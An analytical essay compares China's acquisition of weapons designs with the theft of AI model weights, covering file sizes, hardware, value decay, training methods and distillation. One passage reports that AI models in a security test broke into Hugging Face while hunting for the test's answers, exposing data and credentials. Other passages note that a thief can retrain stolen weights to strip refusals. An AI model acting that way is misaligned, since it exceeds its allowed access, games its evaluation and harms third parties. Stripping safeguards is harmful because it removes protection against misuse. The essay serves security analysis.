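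In 1916 the British engineer Frederick Lanchester proposed a simple model of how much numbers can matter in combat. In his model, when every unit on each side can fire at every unit on the other, a force's strength equals the quality of each unit times the square of the number of units. The number is squared because a larger force fires more shots and spreads the enemy's fire over more targets. China probably has between 400 and 500 J-20s, and the United States has 185 F-22s. By Lanchester's rule, each F-22 would have to be about five to seven times as good as a J-20 for the two fleets to be equally strong.

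Real air combat differs from Lanchester's model, partly because of stealth. If F-22 pilots can detect J-20s without being seen, they can attack a few at a time and leave before the others join in, which largely removes the advantage of numbers. Gilli and Gilli argued in The Diplomat that small defects can ruin a stealth aircraft, so being second best may be worth comparatively little. The United States also has hundreds of F-35s, and neither country could send its whole fleet to one battle.

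They also doubted in 2019 that China had chosen to settle for second best. Russia's Su-57 might be meant to fight at close range and avoid long-range combat, where American fighters are strongest. The J-20 had weak engines and no cannon, so it seemed to be competing with American fighters at long range. More powerful engines for the J-20 are now in production, and China has since built the aircraft in large numbers, which suggests it wants both quality and quantity.

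Missiles are a stronger example, because China can use them to threaten an American aircraft carrier without copying it. Gady pointed out that a long-range anti-ship missile costs at most a little over $1 million, while the carrier *Gerald R. Ford* costs more than $13 billion. For the price of that carrier, China could buy about 13,000 missiles at $1 million each. An attack would cost much more than the missile itself, since China would also have to find a moving ship and get missiles past its defenses.

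Mauro Gilli called this a valid objection but noted that the United States can use the same approach. The American B-1 bomber, for instance, forced the Soviet Union to spend heavily on air defenses. He added that China was also building carriers, fighters and attack submarines, and argued that it either thought its missiles weren't enough or was wasting money. But China could have other reasons for building them, since it can't use anti-ship missiles to escort its merchant ships or patrol distant seas.

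More recent writing has shifted toward production. *The Arsenal of Democracy (2025)* argues that the United States is losing the ability to field its technological edge "at scale, at speed, and under constant pressure". If that is right, an American lead in design may not be enough in a long war, even if Gilli and Gilli are right that the designs are hard to copy.

Stolen data doesn't necessarily save China more time if it aims for a good enough fighter rather than a match for the F-22. A less demanding aircraft is easier to build with or without the data. Suppose that China needs 20 years to match the F-22 with stolen data and 25 without it, but only 12 years to build a good enough fighter with the data and 13 without it. The lower standard gets China a fighter eight years sooner, but theft saves only one year instead of five.

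### Twenty-one Chinese weapons

Official American reports often suggested that hacking was driving China's military modernization but didn't show how. In a thesis, Ellis, an Air Force captain, compared 21 modern Chinese weapons, from fighters and submarines to drones and a tank, rather than looking closely at one or two. Ellis used public sources to list how China had acquired each weapon and how long it took.

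| How China acquired the weapon | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking only | 4 | 19 percent |
| Hacking and other methods | 7 | 33 percent |
| Other methods only | 10 | 48 percent |

The other methods included purchases, licensing, traditional spying, reverse engineering and China's own research. China used at least one of them for 17 of the 21 weapons, and Russia was involved in 13. Ellis concluded that hacking supplemented China's other ways of acquiring technology but was not the main force behind its modernization. That conclusion is reasonable, though the count doesn't measure how much each method contributed, since a weapon would be counted under hacking whether China stole one file or the whole design.

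Some of the classifications are also doubtful. The J-20 and J-31 are classified as products of hacking alone, although both flew with Russian engines and Chengdu had worked on aircraft with canards since the 1970s. The Y-20 is classified as developed without hacking, although Su Bin's group had stolen files on the C-17. Moving these three aircraft to the mixed category would cut the hacking-only category from four weapons to two and raise the mixed category from seven to ten.

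Ellis noted that the weapons developed without hacking often took longer. If we use the midpoint wherever the thesis gives a range, those ten weapons took about 24 years on average, while the eight finished weapons that involved hacking and have a known development time took about 12. One might conclude that hacking halved development time.

But two unusual programs account for much of the difference. The thesis counts 62 years for China's first aircraft carrier, because officials had wanted one since the 1950s, and 55 years for a laser weapon. Excluding them lowers the average for weapons developed without hacking from 24 years to 15. The figures also leave out the J-20 and J-31, which China was still developing in 2015. If those jets took a long time to finish, including them would raise the average for weapons that involved hacking.

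The remaining difference of about three years still doesn't measure how much time hacking saved. Many of the slower programs began before China had hackers, when it was also poorer and had fewer trained engineers, so newer programs would probably have moved faster even without stolen data. China may also have directed its hackers toward favored programs with more money and better staff, and those programs could have been faster even if the stolen files were useless.

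Timing is another problem. The thesis links the Type 056, a small Chinese warship, to data that hackers took between 2008 and 2012, but China produced the first one in 2012 after 10 to 12 years of development, so most of the work was probably complete before the data could have helped. It would be better to compare similar weapons that China began developing at about the same time, some with stolen data and some without, but China keeps secret which designers received the files.

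## Stolen AI model weights

An AI model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine what the model can do. A government that stole the file containing a large model's weights would have a finished product, whereas one that steals a fighter design still has to build the fighter. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a report from the American research organization RAND, says that a leading model's weights give a thief "immediate, deployable capability". The thief would still need chips to run the model and could not easily build the next one. Rivals also tend to match a leading model within months, so the theft might save much less time than the developer spent.

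### Why weights differ from a blueprint

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It turns the text so far into numbers and multiplies them by its weights in many steps to get a probability for every possible next token. The weights start random. During training, the developer's computers compare the model's predictions with real text, adjust the weights slightly to make the right token more likely, and repeat this over trillions of tokens. The developer then trains the model further, for example on programming problems and on people's ratings of its answers.

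By the end of training, whatever the model has learned about programming or chemistry is in the weights. Nobody fully understands how these numbers represent it, but a computer can run the model without that understanding. It only needs to load the numbers and do the multiplications, a process engineers call inference.

Gilli and Gilli argue that stolen drawings leave out tacit knowledge. A drawing of a turbine blade, for example, does not include the skill of the workers who cast it. This argument barely applies to a thief who only wants to run a stolen AI model. If the model can write software, that skill is in its weights, and anyone who copies the file gets it too.

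The copy is also exact, unlike Tupolev's copy of the B-29. A thief can run a stolen model without knowing how to train it, just as Soviet crews could fly the three B-29s that landed intact in the Soviet Far East without knowing how to build them. The thief can also duplicate the weights for the price of a disk drive, but still needs chips and electricity to run them.

### The size of one model

The leading American companies don't publish the size of their best models, but the French company Mistral AI lets anyone download the weights of its largest, Mistral Large 4. Spider's Web's *Najpotężniejsze AI z Europy dostępne za darmo* (2026) gives its size as about 1.05 trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up the weights. Each parameter takes up one byte in the official version, so the file is about 1.05 terabytes.

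A terabyte is not much data by the standards of past thefts. The NSA attributed the theft of 50 terabytes to one Chinese hacking campaign, which is more than 45 times the size of this model. The hackers who broke into Boeing claimed less, 65 gigabytes of C-17 files, or about a sixteenth of the model's size. The model file contains 8.4 trillion bits, so a connection that carries 10 billion bits a second could move it in 14 minutes. At a tenth of that speed, it would take 2 hours and 20 minutes.

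To run the model at a useful speed, the thief must fit all the weights into the chips' memory. Mistral Large 4 is divided into 128 specialized parts called experts. It uses only a few of them for each token, so about 52 billion parameters are active at a time, which cuts calculation by about 95 percent. The chips must still hold the other experts because the next token may need them.

One common type of AI chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, and a server usually contains eight of them, for a total of 1,128 gigabytes. That is barely more than the size of the file, and the model also needs working memory for the text it is processing, which can run to a million tokens. Unsloth's *Mistral Large 4*, a guide by a company that makes compressed versions of models, recommends about 1,200 gigabytes in total. One server is slightly too small, but two have 2,256 gigabytes, enough for the weights and a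 long document or many users at once.

The same arithmetic applies to the previous model, Mistral Large 3, which has 675 billion parameters. The one-byte version runs on a single server with eight such chips, according to Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 3 675B Instruct 2512*.

Engineers can shrink a model further by storing each number less precisely.

| Version of Mistral Large 4 | File size | Hardware that can hold it |
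|---|---|---|
| One byte per parameter | About 1.05 terabytes | Two servers of eight 141-gigabyte chips |
| Compressed to about 4 bits | About 610 gigabytes | Four of Nvidia's newer data center chips |
| Compressed to about 1 bit | About 233 gigabytes | A powerful desktop computer with 256 gigabytes of memory |

Compression makes the model worse. By Unsloth's own figures, its smallest version keeps 91 percent of the original's "top-1 accuracy", which seems to mean how often it picks the same next token as the full model. A different token isn't always wrong, but thousands of tokens of computer code would leave many chances for a serious mistake. A thief with access to a data center would have little reason to accept this loss.

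Lautier reports in *Mistral Large 4* that Mistral trained the model on 3,800 Nvidia chips, while the 4-bit version runs on four. Training took nearly a thousand times as many chips, though the two counts may not use quite the same unit. A thief would avoid the training run, the failed experiments before it, and the salaries of the people who planned it.

### How soon outsiders can run a model

Outsiders have no well-documented theft to study. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, identified no confirmed public case of model weight theft as of December 2025. People have leaked weights, most famously those of Meta's LLaMA in 2023, but Meta had already given those to outside researchers.

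The best-known AI security breach since then happened in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers publish AI models, during an internal security test that went wrong. The breach did not centre on weights. According to ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’*, the models were looking for the answers to the test, and Hugging Face said the breach had exposed internal datasets and user credentials.

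The lack of a confirmed case is only weak evidence that nobody has stolen a closed model. A government that stole one would want to keep the theft secret, and the developer might not know about it or might not disclose it.

Open-weight releases are the best substitute for evidence from a theft, because they also let people run a model they did not train. Tech.eu's *Mistral unveils le Chonk* (2026) reported on 6 October 2026 that Mistral had made Large 4 available through its own servers that day. Mistral published the weights on 29 October, according to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*. Hugging Face introduced the model to its users the same day in *Welcome Le Chonk* (2026).

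By November, Hugging Face's staff had run the model on a single Apple computer with 512 gigabytes of memory, according to Spider's Web. The 4-bit version would not have fitted, so they must have compressed it further. The computer produced about 15 tokens a second, faster than most people read.

Outsiders needed days or weeks to get a model running that had taken thousands of chips to train, whereas the Soviets needed 23 months to fly a copy of the B-29, even though they had complete aircraft to work from.

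A thief would probably take longer than these outsiders to get a model running, because Mistral helped them. It gave Unsloth access before the release and published instructions with the weights. A thief with only the weights of a closed model would have no instructions and nobody to ask. The delay would depend on how unusual the model was. A good team might have a model with a conventional design running within weeks, but nobody has published a measurement.

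### Software, chips and tools

The thief would first have to write or adapt software that does the multiplications in the right order and divides the work among many chips. This software is free for models with published designs. For example, the *Mistral-Large-3 Instruct Usage Guide* for vLLM, a widely used program for running models, gives a single command that starts Mistral Large 3 on eight chips.

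But somebody has to add support for each new design. When Mistral released Large 3, the company apologized for not having had time to add the model to Transformers, another popular software library, and asked volunteers to do it. Engineers can work out much of a model's architecture (how its calculations fit together) from the weights. They could then write the missing software, but an error in one step might make the model's answers slightly worse without any obvious sign of why. The thief also couldn't compare those answers with the original's unless the model was already on sale.

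The thief would need far more hardware to use the model widely than to run one copy. If each copy needs four chips, 950 copies would need 3,800, as many as Mistral used for training. Each copy can handle many requests at once, so 950 copies could do a lot of work. But a country that lacks the chips to train a leading model may also lack enough to run a stolen one for its whole army or for thousands of researchers.

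Prices show roughly how much large data centers matter. Mistral AI lists *Mistral Large 4* at $2.10 per million output tokens. At 15 tokens a second, the Apple computer would produce about 1.3 million tokens a day, which Mistral would sell for about $2.70. That computer costs thousands of dollars and was answering one request at a time, while a data center spreads the cost of its chips over many users.

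Banerjee similarly argues in *Why Steal Model Weights?* that a government such as Russia's could not profit from selling access to a stolen OpenAI model, because OpenAI has more chips and could charge less. He calls the post hastily written, but this argument is consistent with the prices. Selling access would also expose the theft, because a developer can train a model to respond in a particular way to a secret phrase, then try the phrase on any model it suspects is a copy.

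Testing a suspected copy of the model would give its developer much better evidence than anyone has for the J-20 or the Y-20, where investigators can only compare shapes. The developer could run the test only if the thief let outsiders use the model. A military or intelligence agency could prevent testing by keeping the model on its own computers, just as a country can hide what it has learned from a stolen radar manual.

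A thief who had only the weights would also lack the tools that developers build around a model. On its own, a model only produces text. To complete a long programming job, it needs software that lets it open files, run programs, see the results and try again. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count this software, often called scaffolding or a harness, among the techniques that can improve a trained model's performance. A thief could use public versions, but the stolen model might do worse with them than with the tools its developer designed for it.

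### What the next model requires

A model's weights are the result of training, and they leave out most of the information about how the developer produced them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call that information algorithmic insights, the methods and experimental findings that let a laboratory train models better or more cheaply. They divide these insights into three groups. Some concern the main training run, such as how to design the model or clean its data. Others improve a model after that run, and the rest make a finished model cheaper to run or better at its tasks.

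Reinforcement learning from human feedback is a method of training a model on people's ratings of its answers. A rival that stole the method before its inventors published it would not have gained a new model to run, but it could have used the method to make every model it trained afterward more useful.

Among language models from 2012 to 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months, or by a factor of almost three each year. Suppose a leading laboratory can train a model in three months on 10,000 chips. A rival whose methods were a year behind would need about 28,000 chips to train an equally good model in the same time. If the rival stole the methods, it would need 18,000 fewer chips for this model and could save again on the next. If it stole the weights instead, it would avoid this training run but would still need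 28,000 chips to train another model like it.

This probably overstates what a rival would gain by stealing methods. Researchers publish many of the improvements behind the trend, so a rival does not need to steal them all. The data also end in 2023, and the trend may have changed since.

Stolen training methods resemble stolen weapon designs much more than stolen weights do. The RAND researchers point out that a training recipe is valuable only to someone with enough chips, data and engineering talent to use it. A thief who lacks these could still sell the recipe to someone who has them. Some insights are much easier to pass on than the know-how behind a jet engine. The idea behind the transformer, the architecture of nearly all current language models, is simple enough to explain in a conversation, but other insights are spread over tens of thousands of lines of code.

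The RAND researchers use the Chinese company DeepSeek to show how much good training methods can save. Its V3 and R1 models competed with leading American ones on several tests and reportedly took about a tenth of the computing power and budget to train. DeepSeek put the computing cost of V3's final training run at $5.6 million, but this excluded earlier research and experiments. Outside analysts estimated that the company had spent well over $500 million on hardware. A thief who got the final training method would avoid many of the experiments behind it, which may have cost more than the final run.

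| What a laboratory needs | Does it come with stolen weights? | To run the model | To train a successor |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trained numbers | Yes | Essential | Useful as a starting point |
| Architecture | Mostly | Essential | Useful |
| Software for running models | No | Essential, but often public | Needed for testing |
| Chips | No | A few for one copy, thousands for heavy use | Usually thousands |
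| Training data | No | Not needed | Essential |
| Training methods | Mostly not | Not needed | Essential |

Stolen weights help a thief build a successor model because the thief can train them further instead of starting from random weights. After the October preview of Large 4, Mistral trained the model for three more weeks, which raised its score from 28 to 41 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of whether a model can complete tasks by typing commands into a computer. A skilled thief with good training problems might achieve a similar gain with a stolen model. The thief could not rely on this indefinitely, because developers also replace the underlying model from time to time.

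Banerjee suggests that a model trained on its developer's internal documents might reveal some of the company's methods when asked, though a reader replied that the documents were probably not in the training data. Banerjee also thinks that anyone able to steal the weights has probably stolen many of the methods. If so, a real thief would be better off than this comparison suggests. A rival might instead get the methods without the model, according to the RAND researchers, because a company can keep its weights on a few guarded servers, while its methods are in documents, chat messages and employees' heads.

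### How quickly weights lose value

Stolen data about an airframe can stay useful for decades, but AI models go out of date much faster. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into an index of how capable models are. From February 2024 to June 2026, models that reached the top of that index stayed there for a median of about seven weeks.

Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 3* (2025) lists the model's release date as 2 December 2025 and its deprecation date as 31 October 2026, less than 11 months later, and advises developers to use Large 4 for new work. The preview of Large 4 was superseded even faster. Someone who stole its weights on 6 October would have had the version that scored 28 percent, and by the end of the month anyone could download the version that scored 41 percent.

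A thief could use stolen weights for years, even after better models appear, so seven weeks is a poor measure of how long the weights are useful. How much the theft accelerates the thief's program depends on when the thief could have had an equally good model without stealing it.

A thief willing to use open-weight models would have to wait only a few months for one as capable as a stolen closed model. Epoch found that the best open models trailed the best closed ones by about four months in 2026. A thief who stole a closed model on the day of its release and took a month to get it running would have the capability about three months before a similar open model came out.

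The time saved is roughly *L* + *E* − *S*, where *L* is how far the best freely available models lag behind, *E* is how long before release the theft happened, and *S* is how long the thief needs to get the model running.

| Situation | *L* | *E* | *S* | Months saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen on release | 4 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Stolen three months before release | 4 | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| Stolen on release, but hard to run | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
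| Thief's own laboratory is two months behind | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The last row may describe China, whose companies make most of the strongest open-weight models. Lautier reports that Mistral Large 4 ranked fifth among open models on a general index of ability, and news.at reports that Chinese models ranked above it. A Chinese laboratory would therefore have gained little by stealing Mistral's weights.

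The four-month lag is an average over many tests, and it could be much longer for a particular skill, such as breaking into computer networks. It would also grow if companies stopped publishing their best weights.

Once a model is on sale, a thief could also pay for access, so stealing the weights would save no time on ordinary work such as translating documents or writing routine software. But if the thief runs a stolen copy, the developer can't see the requests, refuse dangerous ones or close the account. Mistral says Large 4 refuses 96.6 percent of malicious requests about cyberattacks, but someone with a model's weights can retrain it to comply. Weights are therefore most valuable to a thief who wants to do something the developer would not allow, or who wants a model the developer has not released.

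### When a few months could matter

A few months' lead in fighter aircraft would hardly affect the military balance, because an air force needs years to build a fleet and train pilots. A few months with a better AI model could matter more if the model speeds up AI research itself. Banerjee sees "decent value" in stealing such a model before its release. He imagines that OpenAI has a model that makes its research five times as fast, and argues that a country that stole it would find it dramatically easier to overtake the leader.

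Suppose a rival used such a model for four months before it could have obtained a similar one by other means. In those four months, it would complete research that would have taken 20 months at its old pace, a gain of 16 months. This assumes that the model speeds up every part of the work.

Researchers spend much of their time waiting for experiments to finish, and a model that writes code faster would not speed up the chips running them. If waiting takes up half the time and the model speeds up only the other half, a month's work would take 0.6 months. The rival would do 6.7 months of work in four months, a gain of less than three months. A rival with few chips would wait longer for its experiments and gain less. Experiments would hold up the rival's progress, much as the engine held up China's fighters.

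The leader would also be using the model, and would probably have started first. By Banerjee's numbers, the leader would also do 20 months of research in those four months. The theft would keep the rival from falling 16 months further behind, but would not put the rival ahead. To overtake the leader, the rival would also need more chips or better methods, or the leader would have to stop to deal with safety problems.

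All of this depends on models speeding up research a great deal. Bengio and colleagues consider it plausible that AI progress will accelerate dramatically by 2030 if AI systems begin to speed up AI research, and equally possible that progress will slow down or continue at its recent pace. The argument that a short lead is worth little is strongest if progress stays steady, because rivals then catch up when expected.

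Even at today's pace, a short lead could have lasting effects in cyber operations, because an agency that broke into a rival's networks during those months would keep the data it copied after the model was out of date. The Hugging Face breach suggests this concern is realistic. OpenAI said that the models involved included an unreleased one more capable than its GPT-5.6 Sol, and that it had made them less likely to refuse such work for the test. A thief could also reduce a stolen model's refusals.

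The developer can use the same technology to help defenders. After the breach, OpenAI gave Hugging Face access to its models to help Hugging Face strengthen its security. If defenders find and fix most of the weaknesses first, a thief with a stolen copy gains little. But the thief needs only one important system where the fixes haven't been installed. An attacker with a few months' head start could therefore do considerable damage, though a government with capable hackers could have done some of it without the model.

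### Learning from a model's answers

A rival can learn from a closed model without getting its weights. In a process called distillation, a developer sends a model a large number of questions, collects the answers and trains another model to respond in the same way. Companies often do this with their own models to make smaller and cheaper ones. American companies have accused Chinese developers of doing it with American models without permission.

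Distillation resembles reverse engineering because the rival works from a finished product and not from its design. But a distiller sees only the teacher model's outputs, while the engineers who took apart the B-29 could measure every piece.

Distillation, which trains a "student" model on the outputs of a "teacher" model, takes more work than running stolen weights because the developer needs a model to start from and chips to train it on. The student also usually remains weaker than the teacher, especially on questions unlike those in its training. The developer must also have access to the teacher, which usually means waiting until it is on sale, while a thief might get the weights months earlier.

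The answers themselves can be cheap. A million answers of 1,000 tokens each would cost $2,100 at Mistral's price. The leading closed models cost more, and their developers can block customers who seem to be collecting answers for training.

Stolen weights would make distillation easier. Suppose the teacher has to complete the sentence "The capital of Australia is" and gives "Canberra" a probability of 90 percent and "Sydney" 8 percent. A customer usually sees only the word the model chose. A thief who has the weights can see the probability of every possible word, and can train the student to match them all by minimizing

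−Σ *p* log *q*

where *p* is the probability the teacher gives each word, *q* is the probability the student gives it, and the sum covers every word in the vocabulary. The student then learns from a single example that Canberra is right and that Sydney is a common mistake. The thief also pays no fees and has no account for the developer to close. A country with few chips might use a stolen model in this way to make a smaller one that it could afford to run widely.

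Outsiders would find it hard to tell how much a rival had gained from distillation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues credit DeepSeek's success partly to methods that included distillation from reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. But a company can distill its own reasoning models, and DeepSeek has published work in which it did so. A student model that identifies itself by another company's name looks suspicious, but its training data may only have included that company's model outputs, which people post online in large numbers.

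Distillation could also make stolen weights less valuable. If it helps open-weight developers stay within about four months of the leaders, stealing a leading model would put a rival only a few months ahead of where it would be if it waited for a free release.
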